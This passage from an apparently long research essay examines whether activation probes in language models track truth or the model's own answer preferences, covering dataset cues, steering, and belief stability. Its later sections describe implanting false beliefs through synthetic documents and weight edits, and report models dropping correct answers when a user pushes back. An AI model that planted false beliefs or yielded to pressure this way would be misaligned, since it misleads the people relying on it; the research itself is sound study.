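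| CSQA (common sense) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Results on code resemble those in the last three rows. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested probes on six diffusion models that write programs and found no consistent advantage over confidence. Steering produced no dependable gain either.

### Directions that fail on other questions

A direction that represents truth in general should work on new subjects. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CSQA and FEVER, the average AUROC for each of eight models was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so most of those probes tended to rank right answers below wrong ones.

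Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC on a dataset left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. But those averages cover only SciQ, CSQA and FEVER, where P(True) already works well, at least for Qwen2-7B. A direction that tracks the model's own preference could therefore have transferred just as well.

Armstrong and colleagues had mixed results. Their ARC direction improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on biology exam questions by 20 points. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a text, it reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points in three models. It added only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, where a direction derived from TruthfulQA's own questions added 38 to 45. They also had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0%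 for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7%.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by the angles between directions. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions from ARC, biology and TruthfulQA all had absolute cosine similarities below 0.16 with one another. From this, they conclude that models represent several independent kinds of correctness.

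Noise accounts for some of this apparent independence. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 dimensions, and the direction is an average over only 50 questions. If the differences were pure noise with a spread of $\sigma$ in each dimension, their average would still have a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{2048/50}=6.4\sigma$. Armstrong and colleagues report a length of $8.1\sigma$ for ARC, so at most $1-6.4^2/8.1^2$, or 38%, of its squared length is signal. Two estimates of the same direction from separate sets of 50 questions would therefore have a cosine of at most about 0.38, which makes a value below 0.16 less striking than it would be if the maximum were 1. The angle is also a poor guide to transfer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions were nearly perpendicular, yet the ARC direction worked well on biology.

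### Answer mass

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that these directions mainly reflect the model's own preferences. Their central quantity is answer mass, the total probability of all continuations that give the same answer:

$$m(a)=\sum_{y\text{ gives answer }a}P(y\mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question. If a model writes "Austin" with probability 50%, "It's Austin" with 20% and "The capital is Austin" with 10%, the mass of *Austin* is 80%. Yu and colleagues call the set of these continuations an answer basin. The word has nothing to do with attraction here: nothing moves toward a basin or returns to it after a nudge.

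The hypothesis is that two directions in activation space, each the same for all questions, track how the model distributes mass over possible answers. Before the model answers, one direction would show how concentrated the mass is. Yu and colleagues measure concentration by $\sum_a m(a)^2$, the chance that two sampled answers agree, which is 0.68 if *Austin* has 80% of the mass and *Houston* has 20%. After the model answers, the other direction would show how much mass that answer has compared with the alternatives.

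To measure mass, they either sampled many solutions and counted the answers, or lettered the possible answers and read the probability of each letter. They averaged over different orders of the options so that any bias toward the letter A would cancel out. In four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models, probes on the activation before the answer correctly identified which of two new questions had the more concentrated answers in 63% to 78% of pairs.

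### Separating mass from correctness

Correct answers usually have more probability mass than wrong ones, so Yu and colleagues looked for questions where they have less. They trained one probe on "aligned" pairs, in which the right answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and another on "conflict" pairs, in which it had much less. Both probes learned to score right answers higher. On new questions from ARC, BBQ (a test of social bias) and SafetyBench, the aligned probe beat text probability in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the conflict probe did worse than text probability in all 12.

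Aligned and conflict training would have produced the same direction if the probes measured truth alone, but different directions if they measured a mixture of truth and preference. Suppose the first coordinate represents truth and the second represents preference, and that aligned training gives the direction (1, 2) while conflict training gives (1, −2). If a right answer differs from a wrong one by (1, 1), because it is true and the model also prefers it, it scores 3 higher along the aligned direction but 1 lower along the conflict direction. The conflict probe therefore picks the wrong answer even though its direction includes truth. So the test shows that preference strongly affects these probes, but it does not show that truth is absent from them.

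The effect was smaller on GSM8K's math problems. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the aligned training pairs, the right answer appeared 108 times on average and the wrong one once. In the conflict pairs, the right answer appeared 26 times and the wrong one 102 times. The probes then chose among the sampled solutions to 188 new problems. The aligned probe was right on 78.7% and the conflict probe on 70.7%, a difference of 15 problems. Whenever all 128 solutions agree, any probe picks the same answer, so the conflict probe's high score doesn't necessarily count against the hypothesis.

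In their second test, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on wrong answers. They took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass from each of 100 questions and trained the probes to score the first higher. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer to a new ARC question was correct. The middle column is for probes trained on pairs with large differences in mass, whether or not the answers were right.

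| Model | Text probability | Large mass gaps | Wrong answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

On SafetyBench, the probes trained only on wrong answers beat text probability by 5 to 15 points.

The strongest evidence for the preference hypothesis comes from comparing two studies. Armstrong and colleagues' direction, trained on right answers, was correct on 80% of ARC questions for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained only on which wrong answers the base version preferred was correct on 78%. The studies differ in prompts and training size, among other things, but the small gap suggests that on standard science questions, truth labels add little to information about preference.

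The probe's lead over text probability is less impressive than it looks. The probe was trained on the probability mass the model gave to each option letter after seeing all the options, whereas text probability scores each answer on its own and depends heavily on the answer's wording. Picking the option letter with the most mass would be a fairer baseline, since the probe was trained to reproduce that preference.

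The third test steered one model, Gemma-3-4B. Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between right and wrong answers over 100 aligned questions from BBQ, and separately over 300 from SafetyBench. They then added each resulting vector while the model processed new questions from the same dataset, 200 for BBQ and 600 for SafetyBench, half aligned and half in conflict. The vector raised the probability of the right answer more than that of the wrong one on aligned questions, but shifted probability toward the wrong answer on conflict questions.

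A vector for truth shouldn't reverse this way. But Yu and colleagues built theirs only from aligned questions, so $\Delta m$ was large by design and preference could dominate the mixture. A vector from questions with equal mass on both answers would have been a harder test of their hypothesis.

### How preference could beat the output on misconceptions

Yu and colleagues didn't test TruthfulQA, the dataset where directions outperform output measures by the most. Preference doesn't seem to explain that lead. Fitting a direction to labels could make it favor the answers the model prefers least, but reversing P(True) would only raise its AUROC from 0.477 to 0.523, compared with 0.929 for the direction.

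However, a model's preferred answer can depend on how preference is measured. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, text probability was right half the time, while a probe trained on option-letter mass was right 79% of the time. The activation at the end of an answer therefore contains information about the model's preferences that one output measure misses. A direction on TruthfulQA could likewise beat P(True) by matching what the model would prefer under a different prompt.

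The direction and P(True) could plausibly differ on misconceptions, because the training text contains both popular myths and articles that correct them. A model might repeat a myth when someone asks casually but reject it when writing in the style of an encyclopedia. If P(True) reflects the casual answer and the activation reflects the encyclopedic one, the direction would flag the myth. This would be useful, but it wouldn't help with a falsehood that nothing in the training text corrects.

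Cho and colleagues' steering result also has more than one possible explanation. Qwen2-7B answered more than half of the questions incorrectly, so steering it away from its preferred answers would tend to reduce errors even if the vector contained no information about truth.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the ARC direction to TruthfulQA, where it was right on roughly 36% to 52% of the questions, far below the 72% or more for directions from TruthfulQA itself. This fits the preference account well, because a direction that mostly tracked preference would often have selected the misconception. But the result would look similar if each direction had simply captured the style of its own dataset.

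Activations probably contain more than the model's preference. A probe on activations could detect some associated hallucinations that the answer's probability detected no better than chance. But that probe compared answers to different questions, so unlike the within-question tests of reasoning, it didn't rule out question difficulty as an explanation.

### What labeled answers can teach by accident

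The questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021) target misconceptions, so the true answer often has to deny something, and a probe trained on the dataset's labels can learn to detect denials.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could tell true answers from false ones using six features of their wording, including negation, hedging and length, without seeing the question. On TruthfulQA it had an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.592 without the negation features. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

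They used the newer version of the benchmark, which offers one right and one wrong answer per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the wrong answers were chosen to be similar in format and length to the right ones where possible. Armstrong and colleagues used the older multiple-choice version, which is easier to game. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of its questions correctly without seeing them. The tree does this by comparing the options with one another. Armstrong and colleagues' direction scores each answer separately, so it can't fully exploit those comparisons.

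Cho and colleagues checked whether some other cues could explain their probe's results. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, and the probe still reached 0.926 on new paraphrases of the answers. But a paraphrase of "No, that's a myth" probably still contains a denial, so the probe may still be detecting negation.

Their results for the smallest GPT-2 model are a warning sign. Its AUROC was only 0.634 on SciQ and 0.606 on CSQA, as one would expect from a model that knows little, but 0.767 on TruthfulQA and 0.977 on HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach 0.973 on HaluEval without any knowledge, mainly because its wrong answers average 11.2 words and its right ones 2.3.

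Length may also explain why TruthfulQA probes ranked HaluEval's answers the wrong way round. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than false ones, so $\Delta s$ for length is positive there, while in HaluEval it is strongly negative. Even a small length component in a direction learned from TruthfulQA could therefore reverse the ranking on HaluEval. Cho and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between directions, but a direction unrelated to correctness would score 0.5, not 0.18.

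Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 pairs of answers about similar misconceptions with the cues reversed. The true answer was a bare positive statement, and the false one had the negation, hedging and length of a typical true answer. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA using fixed activations or text embeddings from nine models. On the reversed pairs, five of the nine classifiers were right less than half the time. The one for Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the best probe in Cho and colleagues' study, was right on 26.7%. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA with the cues largely removed, it was right on 45.0%, still below chance.

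On 131 ordinary factual pairs with no deliberate reversal, the nine classifiers trained on the full dataset were right on 53% to 68%. They learned something that carries over to new questions, but much less than the scores within TruthfulQA suggest. The comparison with Cho and colleagues isn't exact, because the two studies may not have used the same layers or prompts.

Cues in the wording explain part of the advantage on misconceptions, but it's unclear how much. An AUROC of 0.715 is well below 0.929, but six hand-picked features can't capture every cue. Namjoo and colleagues mention that other researchers trained a language model to choose between TruthfulQA's answers without seeing the questions, and it was right 83% of the time. However, such a model can also use real knowledge, since some answers are recognizably false even without the question.

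Labeled data doesn't always have this problem. For probes on TriviaQA answers, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) built a control from word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer. The control predicted whether the model's second answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.585.

### An experiment that could decide

One could train a direction on pairs in which the right and wrong answers have equal mass and similar wording. This would make $\Delta m$ and $\Delta s$ zero, leaving only $t$ in the formula. If the model has no direction for truth, the average difference would be noise, and the trained direction would do no better than chance on new pairs. With 200 test pairs, accuracy typically varies by about 3.5 points by chance, so even 60% would be unlikely to be luck.

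When Yu and colleagues plotted right and wrong answers in two dimensions, the groups overlapped more as the difference in mass shrank, which hints at this result. But a plot of the two directions with the most variation can easily miss a third direction that separates the groups.

The test pairs should come from other datasets and include pairs where the model prefers the right answer, pairs where it prefers the wrong one, and pairs where it has no preference. A direction that tracks truth should do better than chance on all three kinds, while one that tracks preference should do better than chance on the first, worse on the second, and no better or worse on the third. Researchers would have to measure the probability mass on each answer under several prompts, including a casual question and a request for an encyclopedia entry, because a preference that appears only under another prompt could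 otherwise be mistaken for truth.

Testing Yu and colleagues' probes on misconceptions would also help. A probe that has learned only which wrong answers a model prefers should choose the misconception when the model prefers it. If Cho and colleagues' method, trained on SciQ, CSQA and FEVER together, chose the true answer to those same questions, the model's preference could no longer explain the method's success.

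Finally, the test should include answers that the model writes itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested a probe on arithmetic problems with a planted mistake. The probe detected the mistake with an AUROC above 0.98 but was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

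## Should a belief that resists change be trusted more?

Right and wrong answers in a dataset often differ in more than their truth. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing a falsehood and training a model to believe it, so they know that the belief is false and where it came from. If the implanted falsehood scores as high as real knowledge on some measure, a high score doesn't prove that a belief is true, however well the measure worked on ordinary questions. The score could still be useful evidence if such falsehoods are rare.

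### Implanting a falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
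- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers compared three methods of implanting a false belief in a model. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to link a subject to a new object, for example linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the falsehood as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

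They then tested how deep each belief went by checking whether the model used it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models usually passed these tests after prompting or document training, with egregious facts as the main exception, and mostly failed after editing.

To test how well implanted beliefs resist change, researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Beliefs implanted by prompting often collapsed, while those implanted by training on documents mostly survived, apart from some egregiously false ones. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called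 it false when asked to critique a text about it. Longer reasoning hardly weakened the implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B.

### Which falsehoods look like knowledge

The last test compared the model's activations for implanted falsehoods with those for real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to each implanted falsehood and the fact it replaced. Whether the falsehood was implanted by prompting or by document training, the probe usually classified it as true and the real fact as false, unless the falsehood was egregious.

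The result for prompting is more troubling, because the probe classified the prompted claims as true even though the model often abandoned them when challenged. This fits the view that such probes largely track which answer the model currently favors.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues included implanted facts in the probe's training data. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. After document training, the probe missed every falsehood about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. It still detected most of the other falsehoods.

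The probe may have recognized traces of the training documents rather than the model's disbelief in those facts. It relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a statement seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A misconception picked up from ordinary text wouldn't carry those traces, so it could be harder to detect.

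These tests didn't cover basin width or loss curvature. One could implant true and false claims in a model, using equal numbers of similar documents for each, and compare the two groups on both measures. A measure that scored both groups the same would reflect how well the model had learned a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

### No sign of doubt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran a similar test with the Jacobian lens, which made *Texas* readable partway through the Dallas example. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B during an answer. When the prompt contained a false fact, the original model's count rose well above its usual level. After document training on one falsehood, the count for that falsehood was no higher than for true facts, though it remained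 high for other falsehoods. The lens can therefore show that a model rejects a claim, but it can't distinguish a falsehood the model has accepted from a true fact.

They also trained a single model to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt, using documents about roughly 10,000 invented facts. On simple questions about falsehoods it had never seen, the share of responses in which it acted on the falsehood without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The lens showed little sign of doubt in this model either, but the model gave up its false claims under pushback more readily than models each trained on a single falsehood. Two plausible tests of belief depth therefore gave different results for the same model.

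Further training rewarded the model for acting on the falsehood without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A developer who trained a model to have stable activations would run the same risk, since the training could stabilize errors along with knowledge.

### Training that settles in the wrong place

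A false belief can become stable without anyone implanting it deliberately. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training signal has a persistent bias. The problem appears even in a model with one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. If the right answer is 4 but the training data give $y=5$, training settles at $w=5$. The gradient there is zero and the second derivative is 1, as they would be at $w=4$ with correct data, so neither convergence nor curvature reveals the error.

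For a realistic case, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K math problems. They multiplied the final answer by 1.25 on problems that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions, and left the other answers correct. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, while accuracy on new problems of the affected kind fell from 67% to about 6%. Accuracy on other problems fell only from 77% to 70%, so the damage was mostly limited to the affected kind.

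This is clear evidence that a low, steady training loss doesn't guarantee that what a model learned is true, but it is weaker evidence about what the model believes. The altered solutions kept the original reasoning and added a final step that scaled the answer, so the model may still have worked out the right number before scaling it, and its activations might contain that number.

### Are confident errors easier to disturb?

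*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) uses its title phrase for errors that are confident, coherent and locally stable. It proposes a risk score based on the Jacobians that link a model's hidden state at one token to its state at the next. The score would combine properties such as how close these transitions are to instability and how unevenly they stretch disturbances, but the paper doesn't compute it for a language model.

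The paper tests a score based on behavior instead. GPT-4.1 mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions under three prompts: one forced an answer, one allowed the model to abstain, and one told it to criticize its own answer first. The score for question $i$ is

$$h_i=V_i+O_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's stated confidence across the prompts. $O_i$ is 1 if the forced answer was wrong and the model gave it a confidence of at least 80%, and 0 otherwise. For example, stated confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 give $V_i=0.16$, and a wrong forced answer raises the score to 1.16.

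When averaged within each of 11 subjects, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with how much the self-critical prompt helped. Nearly all of that correlation came from $O_i$, which requires the correct answers. The variation in confidence alone had a correlation of −0.04, while the plain error rate had a correlation of 0.85, higher than the full score's. The test therefore does not support the proposed Jacobian score or the use of stability to find errors in answers nobody has checked.

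In a separate experiment, Okutomi added slight random noise to the input vectors of three open models and measured how far the final-layer activation moved relative to the size of the noise. The table shows how much larger this relative movement was for confident errors than for confident right answers.

| Model | Extra movement for errors | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | −2.8% to 7.5% |
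| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.1% | −1.0% to 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | −5.9% to 6.9% |

All three intervals include zero. This comparison is more useful than most because both groups of answers were confident, but random noise could miss a difference along the network's few most sensitive directions. The main text also leaves it unclear whether the groups were based on each open model's own answers or on GPT-4.1 mini's. If they were based on GPT-4.1 mini's, some of the "errors" could be questions that the open model would have answered correctly, which would make any difference harder to detect.

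### Familiar and unfamiliar claims

Stability may depend on familiarity. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* with statements that are neither true nor false. Some were about well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates, used names the researchers expected no model to have seen.

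They trained probes on the activations of 16 models to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabeled one group of those other statements as true, retrained the probes, and counted the actual true statements that the probes no longer classified as true. They also relabeled random vectors as a control. The table gives these counts as a share of all true statements tested.

| Group relabeled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
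| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Familiar fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The figure for word definitions understates the loss, because the original probes classified only 70% of those true statements as true. Almost half of the statements in that 70% were no longer classified as true.

Dies and colleagues credit familiarity because activations for well-known fiction lay in a more distinct region, while those for unfamiliar names lay close to factual statements. A probe can therefore move fiction to the "true" side without disturbing much else. Another possible explanation is spelling, since the unfamiliar names had letter patterns like those in factual statements and the fictional names didn't. But they point out that among word definitions, fiction had the most distinctive letter patterns even though its activations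 were closest to those of factual statements.

The size of the groups could also matter. The datasets had more statements with unfamiliar names than statements from fiction in all three subjects. For word definitions, there were 3,500 with unfamiliar names and 2,448 from fiction, compared with 2,469 true statements. Relabeling a larger group can move the probe's boundary more, so a fair comparison would relabel equal numbers.

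In this experiment, only the probe changed. Dies and colleagues also tested the models' behavior by placing 100 of the unfamiliar or fictional statements in the prompt before asking about a true one. Unfamiliar statements again had the larger effect, but the gap was much smaller. The models stopped endorsing 36.3% of the truths about cities after reading unfamiliar statements and 26.1% after reading fictional ones. For medical uses, the figures were 27.1% and 24.6%.

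City locations were the most stable subject for the probes, but under prompting the models lost more correct beliefs about cities than about any other subject. Dies and colleagues suggest that the models had more correct beliefs about cities to lose. But dividing by the number of truths each model endorsed at first doesn't restore the order found with the probes. With unfamiliar statements, the models stopped endorsing 59% of those truths for cities, 66% for medical uses and 53% for word definitions, which had been by far the least stable subject for the probes.

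Even if familiarity does protect a boundary, a familiar statement can still be false. Models have also seen popular misconceptions many times, and the experiments counted losses only among true statements.

### Why stability can be good evidence

We have good reason to expect true beliefs to resist change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, initially equally likely, and each document independently gives the right one 70% of the time. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Each document multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 7/3. An answer that leads by one document has a 70% chance of being right, and one opposing document would produce a tie. With a lead of five, the chance rises to 98.6%, and a tie would take five opposing documents. In this example, the beliefs that are hardest to change are also the most likely to be true.

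The reasoning depends on the five documents being independent. If the other four are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the chance of being right is still 70%. A model that counted them separately would hold the answer as firmly as if it had a 98.6% chance of being right.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a stable answer is right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{stable})=\frac{P(\text{right})\,P(\text{stable}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{right})\,P(\text{stable}\mid\text{right})+P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{stable}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

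Suppose a model faces ordinary factual questions and questions that invite a popular misconception:

| Invented numbers | Ordinary questions | Popular misconceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that are right | 80% | 40% |
| Right answers that are stable | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answers that are stable | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that a stable answer is right | 92% | 31% |

For ordinary questions, learning that an answer is stable raises the chance that it is right from 80% to 92%, since $0.72/(0.72+0.06)=0.92$. For misconceptions, the same finding lowers the chance from 40% to 31%, since $0.24/(0.24+0.54)=0.31$. Stability is evidence of truth only when right answers are stable more often than wrong ones. Wrong answers may be stable more often where the training text repeats a myth more consistently than its correction.

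Language models may also be poor at discounting weak sources. When Slocum and colleagues attributed their synthetic documents to well-known institutions instead of fictional ones, the model's belief in the falsehood hardly changed. Clear, consistent repetition mattered much more. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe the claim. If ordinary training has a similar effect, articles that debunk a myth could help entrench it.

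### What happens when someone pushes back

The invented numbers can be compared with results from a real model. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) asked Qwen3-4B 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, then told it "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model had answered 66% correctly. Given up to 1,024 tokens to reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Assuming it kept all the others, 75% of the answers it kept were right. (This figure would be higher if some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers.) The answers that resisted change were therefore more likely to be right than the model's original answers as a whole.

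With only 96 tokens, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. The same calculation gives 67%, barely above the starting point. Since the questions and the model were the same, how informative resistance is depends on whether the model has enough tokens to check its work. A small change to an activation is a different kind of challenge, because it gives the model no reason to reconsider.

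Larger models don't all behave alike. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on 200 math and reasoning questions. After "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 2 of its 169 right answers, while GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of 133 and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones. That left GPT-5.2 with 61 right answers and 61 uncorrected wrong ones, so an answer it kept was right only half the time, compared with two thirds before the challenge. The wording also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 of its 131 right answers after "Are you sure?" but 93 after "You are wrong!" These tests therefore measure, in large part, how a model responds to a doubtful user.

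A true belief can also be fragile even when the model gives the same answer every time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of related facts better predicts how robust a belief is. Their score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of its success rates on neighboring questions. If the model always gets the main question right but gets two neighbors right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.6$. When other agents pressured the model, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the 35% with the lowest.

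This supports the idea that connected knowledge resists interference. But all the selected beliefs were true, and the score requires correct answers to neighboring questions. Related beliefs can support a falsehood too. For each falsehood, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, and more varied documents about that world made the model apply the falsehood more widely.

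### Resistance to the right evidence

A belief can resist random disturbances and still change when the model sees relevant evidence. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated a scientific search in which a model looked for the best region of a five-dimensional space. They selected 19 runs in which the model had settled on a broad, easily reached region although a narrow, remote one was better. Up to ten accurate observations from random locations corrected none of these errors, but five observations from near the better region corrected all of them.

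Zhang and colleagues also built 19 matched cases with the same past observations, but in which the model's preferred region really was better. None of the new observations overturned those correct beliefs. The true and false beliefs had been equally resistant to random evidence, and only observations from the neglected region distinguished them. The researchers knew where that region was because they had designed the landscape.
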